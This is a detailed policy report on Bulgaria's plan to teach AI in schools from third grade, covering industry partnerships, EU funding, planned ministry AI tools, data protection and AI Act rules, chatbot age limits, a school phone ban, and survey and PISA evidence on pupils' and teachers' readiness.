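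He also said the pandemic had shown that schools need a balance between technology and traditional teaching. He hopes AI will eventually adapt to each pupil's strengths and weaknesses. The portal cannot do that because it is a library for teachers, and a teacher who wants to adapt a project to a weaker group still has to do so by hand or with another tool.

### A chipmaker's lessons

Nobody appears to have objected publicly to Intel's role. Georgi Valchev called the partnership "extremely important", saying it opens up ways to use technology sensibly and in moderation.

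Intel's role calls for some caution because the company sells processors, and it gains when schools buy computers and when people expect AI to be useful everywhere. Its lessons can still be good, since companies often know the technology better than a ministry does, and Intel has less to gain from a Bulgarian lesson plan than a firm that sells chatbots to schools. The more likely problem is emphasis, because a technology company's lesson will probably spend more time on building something with AI than on when not to use it.

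The ministry's approval of textbooks is a check on this kind of problem. It isn't clear whether anyone reviewed the Intel materials in a similar way before they went up on a ministry web address, where teachers will reasonably assume that somebody did. The portal's openness partly makes up for this, because teachers can add their own lessons and outsiders can read what is there. A reviewer could count how many of the AI lessons ask pupils to reject an answer or do a task without the tool. The memorandum is also worth checking for who pays for translation and whether Intel receives any data on users.

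Google is involved as well as Intel. Under Galin Tsokov, the ministry agreed a pilot with Google to bring its newest educational tools, some of them AI-based, to more than 200 schools, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Google to bring cutting-edge educational tools to 200 Bulgarian schools*. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science also commissioned a readiness study, for which the software association BASSCOM drew the working group from its own circle. So the technology industry has supplied tools, lessons and part of the evidence on whether schools are ready for them. Each of these arrangements is defensible, but the ministry would have a stronger case if teachers or researchers with no commercial interest had evaluated at least one of them.

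The partnership with Intel, or at least its main organiser, predates the Vision. The Centre for Creative Training, which brought the portal to Bulgaria with Intel, held a national conference in November 2025 called "Skills for Innovation in Education", almost the same name as the Intel programme. Krasimir Valchev spoke there. The portal would probably have opened even if the ministry had never proposed changing Ordinance No. 5.

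### The €126 million

In March 2026, days after the draft went out for comment, two ministry directors presented a project for the digital transformation of schools on the television channel Nova News. They put its cost at over €126 million, Fakti reported. This project, too, had been in the state's plans for more than a year, although the timing made it look like the budget for the AI plan.

A project with the same name appears in *Индикативна годишна работна програма за 2025 година* (2025), the annual plan of Изпълнителна агенция „Програма за образование“, which manages EU funds for Bulgarian education. Its budget there is 246,473,970 leva, or €126.0 million at the fixed rate of 1.95583 leva to the euro, at which Bulgaria changed currency in January 2026. The name and sum match so closely that this is almost certainly the same project. The agency scheduled the call for January 2025 and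 the deadline for March 2025. There was no competition, because the grant was reserved for the ministry.

The money for the digital project comes from "Education" 2021–2027, a programme funded jointly by the European Social Fund Plus and the Bulgarian state. The programme's total budget is €964.9 million, of which €786.8 million is EU money, according to eufunds.bg. The project takes about 13% of the total budget. If it follows the programme's average split, Bulgaria pays roughly €23 million of the project's cost and the EU pays the rest.

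The plan lists seven activities:

- extending the school system's cloud services and the Digital Backpack, an existing platform for educational services and content
- developing and adapting digital lesson material
- introducing automated processes and AI
- equipping schools with modern, secure technology
- training teachers and other educational staff
- improving pupils' digital skills
- running information campaigns, for example on the benefits of AI, cybersecurity and media literacy

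AI is one of the plan's seven activities and is also part of the campaigns. The campaigns are to cover the "benefits" of AI, with no mention of its limits, which is a little worrying. The plan does not divide the money between the activities, so it doesn't show how much will go to AI.

Bulgaria has roughly 700,000 pupils in about 2,300 schools, so the project is worth about €180 per pupil, or €55,000 per school. The directors said it would last four years, which makes it about €45 per pupil and just under €14,000 per school each year. If AI received an equal seventh of the total, that would be €18 million, or about €26 per pupil over the four years. AI's actual share could be much larger or smaller, since equipment tends to be expensive and the cost of AI tools depends on how much pupils use them.

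These figures are averages. The ministry is the beneficiary and runs the project through its own projects directorate. Schools may take part and spend money under the project, but most will presumably receive logins, training courses or computers rather than money.

Public sources do not establish how much the ministry has spent so far. The directors gave no figure in March, and the agency's document is a plan for awarding grants, so it contains no payments. At least a quarter of the project's four years has probably passed. EU rules allow programmes of this period to pay for work until the end of 2029, and a four-year project that started in March 2026 would overrun that date, so this one probably began in 2025. Krasimir Valchev already called it "ongoing" in November 2025.

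If Georgi Valchev finishes the syllabus reform by the end of 2027, the ministry will have two years before the funding deadline to fit lesson material and AI tools to the new syllabuses. If the reform slips to 2029, the ministry will have to either build the material and tools for syllabuses that are about to be replaced, or wait and risk losing the money.

### Assistants that nobody has shown yet

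The most ambitious promises predate February 2026. In May 2025 Krasimir Valchev announced that the ministry was working with INSAIT, an AI research institute in Sofia, on an application solely for education. Every pupil and teacher would be able to create a personal AI assistant, and schools would test the application first. He gave data security as the reason for building a separate application, BTA reported.

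In November he described something slightly different, saying that Bulgaria would "sooner or later" develop its own closed AI model, with modules to write lessons and exam materials, support assessment and help with administration. According to BTA, he placed it within the digital transformation project and expected it in the near future. This may be the same application described differently, but the modules he listed all help teachers, while in May the pupils were to have assistants too. Either the ministry had narrowed its plans or he was talking to a different audience.

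He did not explain what "closed" meant. It most likely means that only people in the school system could use the model and that their data would stay on servers under the ministry's control. The ministry could download a publicly available model, run it on its own machines and connect it to Bulgarian syllabuses and textbooks. When a teacher asked for a fifth-grade test on fractions, the system would look up the syllabus requirements and have the model write questions to match. Bulgaria would not need to train a large model from scratch, which would use up much of the budget and probably produce a weaker model.

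In March 2026 the directors described a third version, a system that analyses data to spot learning difficulties early. Their example was a pupil who misses a week of school. The electronic gradebook could supply the days of absence and the topics covered, but to use them the system would have to identify the child who is asking.

A single login for pupils and teachers seems to exist. Filip Ivanov, who heads the ministry's information technology directorate, said every pupil and teacher now had a username for all of the ministry's services. He was answering complaints that its platforms were hard to access. A personal assistant would need the login to connect a child to the right class and syllabus, but it is useful whatever happens to the AI plan. It also puts a lot of information about each child in one place, which is why the directors stressed data protection.

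There is no public evidence that the assistants, the closed model or the early-warning system were working in schools by December 2026, or that the pilot with INSAIT had produced results. The directors said the tools would arrive in phases, so their absence in the first year or so is not a sign of failure. But the ministry has not published the order in which it plans to introduce them, so it is hard to say whether any of them is late.

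Pupils already use commercial chatbots, which keep improving. A closed model has to be safer than these products and good enough that a seventeen-year-old would choose it. Otherwise, pupils will use it when the teacher is watching and something else at home. It has a better chance with teachers, who would gain from a tool that covers the Bulgarian syllabus, and with young children, who can't easily open their own accounts.

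### Training teachers

Whether the plan works in third grade depends more on training than on any of these tools, because a class teacher could teach a good AI lesson from a printed page. The ministry has promised a large-scale programme in AI and digital tools under the €126 million project, and clubs where pupils would work on digital literacy and social skills. Georgi Valchev said in October that he relies heavily on the National STEM Centre for further training to go with the portal.

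Neither promise specified how many teachers would be trained or for how many hours. Without those figures, "training" could mean a two-hour webinar or several days of practice with a follow-up visit. Money should not be the main obstacle. Bulgaria has about 60,000 school teachers, so a short course for all of them, at an assumed €100 each, would cost €6 million, less than 5% of the project's budget. At €300 each, it would still take less than 15%.

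Time is scarcer. A sixteen-hour course for each of those teachers would take 960,000 hours in total, mostly after lessons or in the holidays. The ministry could start with the roughly one in five who teach third and fourth grade or computing, but the draft covers ordinary subjects up to twelfth grade, and teachers of subjects such as history would then have to wait. They would also need the course before the new syllabus starts, so the ministry has until the summer of 2028 to train them if the reform keeps to Georgi Valchev's timetable.

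## May nine-year-olds use AI tools in class?

No Bulgarian or EU law appears to set a minimum age for using AI in a lesson. A third-grader may use a chatbot at school if the school has a lawful reason to process her data and the company behind the tool accepts children her age. Few well-known chatbots are open to children that young, so whether she may use one depends mostly on who operates it.

### The ombudsman's opinion

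Velislava Delcheva, the national ombudsman, supported the draft and asked for more rules to go with it. An ombudsman defends citizens' rights against public bodies and can recommend changes to a minister but not order them. She sent her opinion to Sergey Ignatov, and her office published a summary, *The Ombudsman supports the use of artificial intelligence in education*, on 24 April 2026, five days after the election. By then the consultation had probably closed. The ministry does not appear to have replied in public.

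Delcheva called the changes timely and necessary. She expects AI to help pupils with research and creative work, and to improve feedback between teachers and pupils. Her condition is that AI should guide pupils to knowledge without doing the learning for them.

Besides noting the lack of a clear way to assess the new skills, she warned that the plan could widen the gap between schools and between regions, that schools need adequate equipment, and that teachers need good training and support. She is also concerned about children's personal data, plagiarism, and relying too much on the technology. She wants schools to look after pupils' mental health more broadly, for example through programmes that teach children to handle emotions and relationships while the digital world around them changes quickly.

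A minister could deal with most of this through money and training, but a school that gets data protection wrong is already breaking the law, whether or not the draft is adopted. Delcheva asked for additional rules on child protection, transparency and human oversight, but her office's summary does not propose a minimum age. That is a surprising gap in an opinion on lessons for nine-year-olds, especially because she assessed the draft against UNESCO's guidance, which suggests a minimum age.

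### A list of safe tools

The list of certified tools is Delcheva's most practical recommendation. Without one, each school has to do its own checking.

Checking whether an AI tool can be used lawfully takes a school a lot of work. The Danish education ministry's *Tillæg til ”Vejledning om lovlig brug af kunstig intelligens for uddannelsesinstitutionerne”* (2025), a supplement to its guidance on the lawful use of AI, sets out the steps. A school first lists its AI tools, how risky each one is and what personal data it handles. It then works out its own legal role for each tool, and only after that assesses whether the use is lawful. A large Sofia school with a lawyer among the parents might manage this, but a village school with eighty pupils probably won't, and it has no bargaining power with an American software company. With a national list of tools, Bulgaria's education ministry could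 do the work once for all schools.

Deciding what to certify is difficult because companies replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year, so a certificate for the model tested in September could be meaningless by spring. The ministry would do better to certify what changes more slowly, such as the contract, where the data goes, the age settings and what the company may do with pupils' questions. It would still have to test how the tool answers children, and repeat the test after big updates.

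A list of approved tools should also specify what each tool is approved for, because the same chatbot may be fine for a teacher preparing worksheets but unsuitable for a nine-year-old working alone.

### Where the age of 13 comes from

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, recommends in *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023) that governments set a minimum age of at least 13 for independent conversations with generative AI. This limit would not cover a teacher typing in the class's questions. UNESCO's announcement of the guidance spoke more broadly of an age limit of 13 for using AI tools in the classroom, so people who have read only the announcement may think UNESCO opposes any AI in primary school lessons.

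This is advice to governments. It does not bind Bulgaria, and a school that ignores it breaks no law for that reason alone.

The figure of 13 also has a weaker basis than it seems. UNESCO traced it to ChatGPT's terms of use, whose age limits come from a 1998 American law requiring websites to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13. It doesn't come from research on the age at which children can cope with chatbots. UNESCO noted that many people consider it too low.

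Still, UNESCO had good reasons to want some limit. Companies designed most of these tools for adults, and a child may meet unsuitable content or be easier to manipulate. It is an open question whether the ministry wants third- to sixth-graders to use chatbots on their own. If it does, the draft would go against UNESCO's advice for four of the ten grades in the plan.

"Independent" is also vague. Two pupils sharing a computer with the teacher beside them are clearly supervised. When twenty children each have a tablet, the teacher can read only one screen at a time, so the other nineteen are talking to the AI almost independently.

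### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a school or company handles information that could identify someone. With a chatbot, that can include the pupil's login, the questions she types and a recording of her voice. The school needs a legal basis for handling this information, and the obvious options are consent and carrying out a public task.

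The GDPR lets children consent to online services themselves from age 16, but each country may lower the age to as little as 13. Bulgaria chose 14, which pupils reach during seventh or eighth grade. A parent has to consent for a third-grader.

Asking each parent to sign a consent form is a weak solution at school, because consent counts only if people can refuse without suffering for it. The Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection* notes that pupils are not at school by choice, which casts doubt on whether any consent given there is free. If a teacher announces that the class will write stories with a chatbot on Thursday, a parent may sign just to spare her son from being the only one with a worksheet. If the school does rely on consent, it needs an equally good activity for children whose parents refuse, and it has to stop using a child's data if the parent later withdraws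 consent.

The other basis is that the school needs the data to carry out a task the law has given it. Schools already rely on this sort of basis to keep registers and marks, without asking parents for consent. Parents can object to this use of data too, but the school may continue if it has compelling reasons.

At the moment, a Bulgarian school would have to justify using a chatbot by arguing that it serves the general aims of education or of digital skills. Czech schools are in a similar position. RVP.cz's *Umělá inteligence a právo ve škole* (2024), a set of legal answers for Czech teachers, explains that Czech law neither mentions nor forbids AI in education, and that schools can justify using it by the aims of the school act and the digital skills in the national curriculum. If Bulgaria's minister wrote working with AI into Ordinance No. 5, Bulgarian schools could cite a much more specific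 task to justify using AI.

Schools would still have to show that they need the data, which is hardest to do for third grade. If nine-year-olds can learn to check a chatbot's answer from a printed page, it is hard to argue that each of them needs an account. The argument is much easier for sixteen-year-olds who have to keep a record of their own work with AI. The ministry could help by specifying in its syllabuses the grade from which pupils use the tools themselves.

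Besides a legal basis, the school needs a contract under which the company handles pupils' data on the school's instructions and for the school's purposes. An ordinary personal account has no such contract, and the company may use the conversations for its own purposes, such as improving its models. Before giving young children a new AI tool, a school would probably also have to write a data protection impact assessment, which describes what could go wrong and how the school will prevent it. One assessment by the ministry could cover many schools that use the same tool in the same way.

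Schools should also collect less personal data. The ministry's 2024 guidelines already advise teachers and pupils to keep personal information out of AI tools, but young children will find this hard. A nine-year-old who asks for a story about her best friend will naturally give the friend's name, and may add that he has moved because his parents divorced. A contract can't prevent this, but the teacher can reduce the risk by giving the class a made-up character to write about.

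### What the chatbot companies allow

The companies' terms are often stricter than the law. The Czech lawyers advised that using AI in lessons is legal, but that teachers should check each application's conditions and age limits if pupils will use it themselves.

None of the best-known chatbots accepted a nine-year-old with an ordinary account of her own under the terms in force in 2025:

| Chatbot | Personal account | School accounts |
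|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | From 13, or the country's age of consent if higher, with a parent's permission until 18 | A version for universities, and one for teachers in the United States |
| Gemini (Google) | From 13, or the country's minimum for a Google account, which is 14 in Bulgaria; younger children in some countries through a parent's account | Google announced access for pupils of all ages, if the school's administrator turns it on |
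| Copilot (Microsoft) | From 13, or the country's age of consent if higher | From 13, if the school allows it |
| Claude (Anthropic) | From 18 | A version for universities |

Companies often change these terms, and in 2025 they generally moved towards admitting younger pupils through schools. A Bulgarian school would need to read the current terms before signing up and check that an offer made to American schools also applies in the EU.

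Parents can consent to the use of their child's data, but they can't waive a company's minimum age. A teacher also shouldn't get round the age limit by handing a pupil her own laptop with ChatGPT open, because the terms apply to whoever is using the service and the pupil might be able to read the teacher's earlier conversations.

School accounts and tools made for children are therefore the realistic ways for third graders to use AI directly. The children's tools are usually built on one of the large models, with filters and a screen where the teacher can read the conversations. The ministry could also open the school assistant it planned with INSAIT to nine-year-olds, since it would write the terms of use, but it would then be responsible for whether the tool is suitable for them.

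### What the AI Act covers

According to her office's summary, Delcheva referred to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, as identifying education as a "high-risk sector". This is too broad. The Act attaches the label to particular systems according to their intended purpose, and in education it lists four:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or which school a person is assigned to
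- evaluating what pupils have learned, including when the result is used to steer their learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or will be able to reach
- watching for forbidden behaviour, such as cheating, during tests

Lawmakers were concerned that such systems can shape the rest of a person's education and working life. A chatbot does not become high-risk merely because a teacher reads its text about storks aloud in class.

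A cautious principal who believes the EU AI Act treats all AI in education as high-risk might forbid teachers to make worksheets with it. Another might learn that ordinary chatbots aren't high-risk and conclude that no rules apply to them, although the GDPR does.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage and document the risks, test the system, keep automatic records and design it so that people can oversee it. A school that uses the system must follow the maker's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the records for at least six months and tell the people affected. As a public body, it must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using the system.

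Schools do not have to meet these duties until 2 December 2027. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it for education and the other listed uses. Advice written before the postponement can give the wrong date. For instance, the manuscript of the European Commission's revised *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) dates from November 2025.

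The new date falls in the middle of the ministry's €126 million digital project, and some of the tools the project promises are likely to count as high-risk. A system that spots learning difficulties early has to evaluate what a child has learned and suggest what she should do next, which is very close to the second item on the list. The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile individuals. A tool that tracks each pupil's absences and results almost certainly does. If the ministry commissions the system and offers it to schools under its own name, the ministry also takes on the maker's duties.

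Since 2 February 2025, schools have already been banned from using AI to infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. That rules out a camera that reports which children look bored, or software that detects frustration in their voices. The Commission interprets the ban as covering emotions inferred from the body, including the face and voice. A chatbot that infers from a child's typed words that she is sad would fall outside it, though the GDPR would still apply to what she wrote. The ban matters for Delcheva's point about mental health because a school that wants to notice unhappy pupils may find software marketed for that purpose.

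### One lesson, four uses

Imagine a third-grade Bulgarian lesson on describing an animal. The class reads a short text about the white stork, talks about how it is put together, and then each child writes five sentences about another animal. The teacher could use AI at four different points:

| Use of AI | Pupils' data | Account and age | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher has a chatbot write the stork text the evening before | None, if her request does not mention pupils | The teacher's own account | Not high-risk |
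| The teacher puts the chatbot on the big screen and types the class's questions about storks | None, if nobody gives personal details | The teacher's own account | Not high-risk |
| Each pupil asks a chatbot about her chosen animal on a school tablet | Logins and everything the pupils type | A school version open to nine-year-olds; below UNESCO's suggested age if pupils work alone | Usually not high-risk |
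| AI marks the five sentences | Each child's writing and result | An account the school has approved for pupils' work | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |

The first use is the easiest, unless the teacher gives the chatbot a pupil's personal details. If she wants an easier text for one boy, she might tell it his name and that he has dyslexia. That is health information about a child, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary data. She can get the same text by asking for short sentences and common words. She should also choose who gets which version herself, because software that made that choice from the pupils' earlier results would be evaluating their learning and steering it.

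When a teacher uses a chatbot on the big screen, the main concern is the microphone. Many chatbots can hold a spoken conversation, but if the children talk to one, the company receives recordings of their voices. The teacher can avoid this by typing the questions. The AI Act also requires companies to make it clear to people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. What is obvious to an adult may not be obvious to a nine-year-old who hears a friendly voice answer her question, so the teacher should explain it anyway.

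Nearly every rule applies to the tablets. The school needs a legal basis, a contract, a tool that accepts nine-year-olds and probably an impact assessment. The pupils are using the tablets to find out what hedgehogs eat, which they could learn from a library book or by asking the teacher. The school would need a better reason, for example that pupils are learning to notice when an answer doesn't fit their question. If the tool scored each child's questions and made the next task harder or easier, it could become high-risk.

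Of the four uses, the AI Act regulates marking most strictly. It covers evaluating what pupils have learned, whatever form the result takes, so it applies even though Bulgarian third-graders generally receive assessments in words instead of numbers. Third-graders also write by hand, so the teacher would have to photograph their exercise books and could easily upload their names along with their sentences.

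A teacher might grade classwork with a general chatbot instead of a marking program, even though the chatbot's maker may never have intended it for grading children. Under the EU AI Act, someone who gives an ordinary AI system a new high-risk purpose can take on its maker's duties. Applying this rule to a teacher who pastes in twenty pupils' descriptions one evening would be harsh, and regulators may never do so. A principal who made such grading school policy would be taking a more serious risk after December 2027.

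Under the GDPR, which already applies, people generally have a right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. One mark on five sentences is probably not important enough to count, but a final result that affects which school a child can attend would be. Under the ministry's own guidelines, the teacher decides the mark in any case. To really decide it, she has to read the sentences before she looks at the software's suggested mark, because if she just clicks "accept" twenty times, the software has decided the marks. Reading all the sentences properly takes most of the time she hoped to save.

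### Phones in the classroom

Pupils need a device to use AI themselves, and most older pupils carry one. The 2025 proposal to ban phones in schools has not become law. A committee approved a new version on 2 December 2026, and parliament still has to vote on it.

Phones were already banned during lessons when Krasimir Valchev, then minister, proposed a wider ban, according to BNR's *Ministry of Education wants ban on mobile phones in schools*. He wanted it to cover breaks too, with phones taken away before the school day starts. In November 2025 he expected it to take effect in January 2026, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Schools to Ban Mobile Phones as of January 2026* (2025). It evidently didn't, because in 2026 Valchev, by then an MP for the centre-right party GERB, was trying to pass a similar ban through the Child Protection Act.

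His first attempt failed on 1 July, when parliament's social policy committee rejected it. Six members voted for the bill and 14 abstained, according to the newspaper Sega. Progressive Bulgaria, the party whose votes it needed, had technical objections, mainly to another part of the bill that would restrict children's use of social networks. Five months later the education committee approved three bills on children's use of technology at first reading, two from GERB and one from Democratic Bulgaria. A working group is to revise the details before the second reading. A bill has to pass two votes of the full parliament before it becomes law, so the committee's approval is not final, although Sega's *Изненадващо мнозинство забрани социалните мрежи за децата* (2026) ("Surprising majority bans social networks for children") implies that it is.

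The phone ban in Krasimir Valchev's bill keeps the 2025 proposal's exceptions for education, health and emergencies. Many schools already have their own bans. Valchev said in November 2025 that about 800 schools had one, and by February 2026 the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science counted more than 2,000 with a full or partial ban, nearly nine in ten. The increase is so large that the two figures may be counts of different things, but either way a national ban would change less than the political argument suggests.

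The other parts of the bills could matter more for AI. Krasimir Valchev's bill would let children under 16 use audio and video sharing platforms for educational purposes only if a parent or teacher supervises them. Sega's account does not mention chatbots, which are not social networks in the usual sense. But the bill from Bozhidar Bozhanov of Democratic Bulgaria would require every phone and computer sold in Bulgaria to come with parental controls. These would use official lists of forbidden, restricted and high-risk applications and websites, which the State Agency for Child Protection and two ministries would approve. If a chatbot were on one of the lists, the controls might block it on pupils' tablets even when their teacher wanted to use it. The agency and the education ministry would then need to agree on which tools are safe for children, and the ministry doesn't yet have its own list.

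An educational exception for phones would help third-graders little. On her own phone, a child would be using the ordinary version of a chatbot, which has an age limit she doesn't meet and isn't covered by a contract with the school. School tablets or computers avoid both problems, provided the school has enough of them and someone to set them up.

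## How do Bulgarian pupils and teachers use AI now, and are schools ready?

Older pupils in Bulgaria use AI a great deal, and most taught themselves how. Many teachers use it to prepare lessons, but fewer use it in class, primary teachers least of all. Nobody appears to have surveyed third-graders, the youngest pupils in the plan.

The most recent figures come from BASSCOM's readiness study for the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Lachezar Afrikanov and Margarita Lenkova, who wrote the study, ran three surveys from December to February. The study also included twelve focus groups, six with pupils and six with teachers and managers together.

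### Who answered

The surveys covered 10,038 pupils, 1,767 teachers and 210 people in management or administration at 63 schools in 25 of Bulgaria's 28 regions. All three groups answered in 53 of the schools, so adults' and pupils' answers about the same school could be compared.

Only 40 of the 210 school "leaders" in the study were principals, and 106 were deputies. The others included 15 accountants and finance staff, 14 IT managers and 10 secretaries, so some of the answers come from people who have little to do with teaching. When the ministry announced the results, BNR wrongly reported that all 210 were principals.

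The 63 schools volunteered to take part and make up under 3% of the national total. The researchers wanted a wide geographical spread but don't explain how they invited schools. Schools already in favour of AI were probably more willing to join, and the teachers keenest on it were probably more willing to answer. Afrikanov and Lenkova acknowledge this and warn against treating the results as representative of the whole school system.

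About 42% of the pupils came from the city of Sofia and the regions of Varna and Plovdiv. The study gives no results by region or type of school, so it can't show whether a language school in Sofia is ahead of a village school.

It also records pupils' ages instead of their grades. Nearly two-thirds were between 14 and 17. The youngest category, "under 12", has about 430 children, or 4.3% of the sample. Most fifth-graders are 11, so this category may include no third- or fourth-graders, and if it does, the study doesn't report their answers separately. The teachers' survey is more useful for the early grades, because around 540 respondents teach at primary level.

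### What pupils do with AI

The nearly 95% figure includes every pupil who did not answer "never" when asked how often they use AI for learning. Of all pupils, 47.0% chose "sometimes", 29.2% "several times a week" and 18.4% "every day", so slightly less than half use AI for learning at least several times a week.

ChatGPT is the most popular tool, used by 88.5% of pupils, followed by Google's Gemini at 61.1%. Only 10.6% use BgGPT, INSAIT's Bulgarian-language model, although it is free.

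Only 6.5% of pupils said they learned to use AI from school or teachers, while 56.0% said they taught themselves, 18.3% named friends and 16.6% named TikTok or YouTube. Only about a quarter agreed that they learn specifically about AI in at least one subject.

The researchers asked pupils to rate statements about how they use AI from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Getting ideas had the highest average rating (3.73), compared with 3.43 for improving texts and 3.25 for understanding lessons more easily. But 37% agreed that they use AI to finish tasks faster or with less effort, and 26% agreed that it does tasks for them. When pupils described in their own words how AI had helped them most, about 22% of the meaningful answers were about explanations and 19% were about solving problems. The latter could mean either learning to solve problems or copying the solutions.

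The study also warns that daily users are most at risk of letting AI replace their own effort. They score 3.56 on "substituting use", compared with 1.60 for pupils who never use AI, and they have the lowest score for "self-regulation". The two scores mostly measure the same thing. Each averages three statements, and they share two, that AI does the pupil's tasks and that the pupil would prefer it to, with the scoring reversed for self-regulation. Pupils who never use AI also have to score low on a question about letting AI do their work. Daily and occasional users may well differ, but a one-time survey can't show whether heavy use makes pupils avoid effort or pupils who avoid effort use AI more.

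Pupils did very well on "critical AI literacy", averaging 4.12. To score well, they had to agree that they understand what AI is and how it works, that it can make mistakes, and that they need to check its information. This shows that most know they should check, but not whether they do or would notice a mistake. Children under 12 scored 3.88 and 17-year-olds 4.28, so even the youngest group mostly agreed with these statements.

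All of this is self-reported. That makes it fairly good evidence of which tools pupils use, because they have little reason to hide it. It is weaker evidence of cheating, even in an anonymous survey, and no evidence of how much anyone learned. In the focus groups, pupils described photographing test questions and getting answers from AI during the test. This shows that it happens in some schools, but six groups can't show how common it is.

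Some pupils in the focus groups also thought schools should keep AI from the youngest children at first, so that they develop basic thinking skills. One idea was that schools should develop "natural intelligence" before making AI normal. This is only an opinion, but it comes from the generation that uses AI most, and it conflicts with the plan to start in third grade.

### What teachers do with it

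Teachers mostly use AI to prepare for lessons. Of those who gave a meaningful answer about their main use, 39.1% named making tasks and exercises, and 32.5% named planning lessons and materials. Only 12.2% named adapting work to different pupils, although Petinka Karcheva and other primary teachers told BNT they were looking forward to this use.

Teachers rated their knowledge of AI at 4.20 and their teaching practice with it at 3.62. The real gap is probably larger, because two of the nine statements in the practice score are about knowledge (recognising the risks of AI and knowing which tasks don't suit it). Teachers rated themselves highly on both, and the average for the other seven is about 3.4.

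Teachers gave their lowest ratings on two tasks that the draft would make an ordinary part of their job from third grade. Only 49% agreed that they show pupils how to check AI-generated information critically, and 26% disagreed. Only 46% felt confident managing pupils' use of AI in class.

Practice was weakest in primary school, at 3.43, compared with 3.48 in lower secondary and 3.71 in upper secondary. The gap between primary and lower secondary is tiny, and many teachers work at more than one level. Experience made a bigger difference. Teachers in their first five years averaged 3.83, while those with more than twenty years, a much larger group at 43% of the sample, averaged 3.39. Most of these teachers already rate their knowledge highly, so a short course on what a chatbot is would do little for them, and they need practice in running a lesson with one.

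Teachers' lack of confidence is another obstacle. In the focus groups, some teachers worried about losing authority or looking incompetent in front of pupils who know the tools better. This may matter less in third grade, where few children will be experts. Pupils described finding mistakes in tests that teachers had made with AI and not checked. Such mistakes are embarrassing for the teacher, but finding them gives pupils practice in checking AI output.

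Older surveys also found many teachers using AI, but their results can't be used to identify a trend. The World Bank's *Изкуствен интелект в българското училищно образование* (2025) ("Artificial intelligence in Bulgarian school education") summarizes several of them. In a 2023 survey, 77% of teachers had some experience with AI at school, mostly for administration. In a 2024 survey of 1,463 teachers, about half had tried it in their teaching. The lower figure surely doesn't mean that use fell, since the 2023 question was broader and different people answered.

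### Skills that teachers claim and skills that researchers find

Researchers at Sofia University are much less optimistic about teachers than teachers in the BASSCOM survey are about themselves. Their DigitalEdu-SU project concluded that teachers are not prepared for innovative teaching and that pupils lack digital literacy, according to BNR's *We need rules in school, AI can imitate human expression well* (2026). BNR's *Bulgarian education faces a choice* (2026) describes a large national study of digitalisation in secondary education, very probably the same project, and quotes Professor Roumiana Peytcheva-Forsyth on serious gaps in pupils' digital skills. She and her colleagues started the study because international studies had placed Bulgarian teenagers near the bottom in Europe.

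Neither report gives figures or explains how the team tested anyone, so the conclusion is hard to assess. The conclusion is also about digital teaching in general, not just AI.

Peytcheva-Forsyth and Mizova (2025) surveyed two samples of teachers, one from 2024 and one from 2025, using SELFIE for Teachers, an EU questionnaire in which teachers assess their own digital teaching skills. In both samples, most teachers rated themselves low to moderate.

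The BASSCOM survey also relied on teachers' own ratings, so a gap between what teachers believe and what they can do doesn't alone explain the different results. The volunteers in the BASSCOM schools may be more skilled. The questions also differ, since it is easy to agree with "I know what AI is", while SELFIE asks teachers to place themselves on a scale of increasingly demanding practices. Because the plan covers every class teacher in the country, it is safer to assume the lower ratings.

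The most direct test of pupils in the World Bank's report is a 2022 national study of tenth-graders' digital and media skills. The pupils had trouble protecting personal data and devices, working together online and judging information. Many also struggled to extract and interpret information from online texts when the task required critical thinking. Those pupils have since left school, and the test came before ChatGPT, but unlike the BASSCOM survey, it measured what pupils could do.

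### Reading comes first

The newest test results are worse. Pupils from 91 countries took part in PISA 2025, the OECD's international test of how well 15-year-olds can apply what they have learned. Bulgaria came last in the EU in reading, mathematics and science, according to Investor.bg's *PISA 2025*. Dir.bg's *PISA 2025* (2026) reported on 8 September that 42% of Bulgarian pupils reached the basic level in reading, 43% in mathematics and 53% in science.

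In Bulgaria, 58% of pupils are below the basic level in reading and 57% in mathematics. Across the EU, about one pupil in three is below that level in these subjects, and one in four in science, according to Mediapool's *EK* (2026).

According to the newspaper Duma, pupils at the basic level in science can at least recognise the correct explanation of a familiar phenomenon and judge whether simple data support a conclusion. In reading, they can find the main idea of a moderately long text. A pupil needs much the same skills to check a chatbot's answer. Most of the pupils in the BASSCOM survey know that they should check AI, but if they read like the country's 15-year-olds in general, more than half would have trouble checking a moderately long text. Pupils' struggle to extract information, which the Bulgarian teacher Ganka Topalova described to BNT, seems to be a national problem.

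AI explains at most a small part of Bulgaria's falling PISA results. Mediapool's *PISA 2025* notes that the results were already low and are still getting worse. Scores also fell in most OECD countries, according to Сега's *Сривът на PISA 2025 по света е повсеместен и исторически* (2026) ("The PISA 2025 collapse is worldwide and historic"), though a decline in many countries at once could have many causes.

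PISA 2025 also included a test of learning in the digital world, which would be the most relevant result for the AI plan, but no result for Bulgaria appears to be available. It would be especially interesting because most of the Bulgarian pupils tested reached third grade in 2018/19, the first year of compulsory computer modelling. However, it could not show whether the subject helped them, because there is no similar group that went without it.

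The results support arguments both for and against AI lessons in third grade. The argument against is that schools should spend every available minute on reading, because most 15-year-olds read poorly. The argument for is that poor readers are the most likely to believe whatever a chatbot writes, so they need the lessons most. An AI lesson that consists mainly of careful reading, unlike one on writing better prompts, would satisfy both sides.

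### Rules that pupils have not heard of

Schools are least prepared when it comes to rules. When the BASSCOM researchers asked pupils whether their school had rules for using AI in learning, 24.7% said yes, 21.8% said no and 53.5% were not sure. Pupils can't follow rules they don't know about, so in practice three-quarters of them have none.

Managers and administrators partly confirm this. Only 39% agreed that their school had internal rules on AI, while 32% disagreed. They rated procedures for reporting misuse (2.92) and regular updates of the rules (2.89) even lower. Teachers were more positive, and 55% agreed that there was an official policy. Some may have been thinking of the ministry's guidelines or a principal's remarks at a staff meeting.

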